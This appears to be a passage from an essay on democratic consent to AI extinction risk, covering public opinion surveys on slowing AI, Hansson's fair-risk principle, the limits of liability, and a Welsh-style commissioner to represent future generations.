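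People apparently focus on the immediate deaths unless something directs their attention elsewhere. A philosopher cannot fairly claim that the public accepts or rejects Parfit's conclusion. The results support Cremer and Kemp's preference for assemblies over quick polls, because members of an assembly can consider several versions of a question before they answer.

Opinion on slowing AI looks more settled, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults later that year, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

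Neither survey included questions about what chance of extinction people would accept, or how many years they would wait for a cure. "Proven safe" could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Answers also vary by country. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. A worldwide vote might therefore favour faster development than an American one.

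### May a few companies put everyone at risk?

People impose small risks on one another all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians without their consent, and most people accept this because they also benefit from roads and can vote on traffic laws. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A company that endangered everyone and kept most of the profits would fail this test, even if its product did more good than harm overall.

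Liability cannot deter companies from risking extinction as it often deters them from causing smaller harms, so any effective control has to come before a model exists. Suppose a new model raises the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. The expected harm is 8 million deaths, or $80 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. No AI company could pay even a tenth of that, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

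Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, as Häggström accepts. A more practical standard is approval from a body that represents the people at risk and can refuse permission. A national legislature meets part of this standard, but people in other countries have no vote on an American law, for example. An agreement between many countries would represent more of the people at risk, though some of those countries' governments are not democratic. A company that only consults the public does not meet the standard, because it can ignore what people say.

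Sick people, who may have the most to lose from a delay, should have a voice in the decision, but their interest does not entitle a company to decide alone.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Future generations cannot consent, so someone else has to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner cannot overrule these bodies but can review what they do and make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to reach the same goal.

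The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference she made.

A similar office for AI could review safety cases and require a public answer from any regulator that rejected its advice. But its head would have to decide what future people want, and a supporter of the total view would give different advice from someone with a person-affecting view. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by limiting the office to asking whether later generations could reverse a decision, and objecting when they could not.
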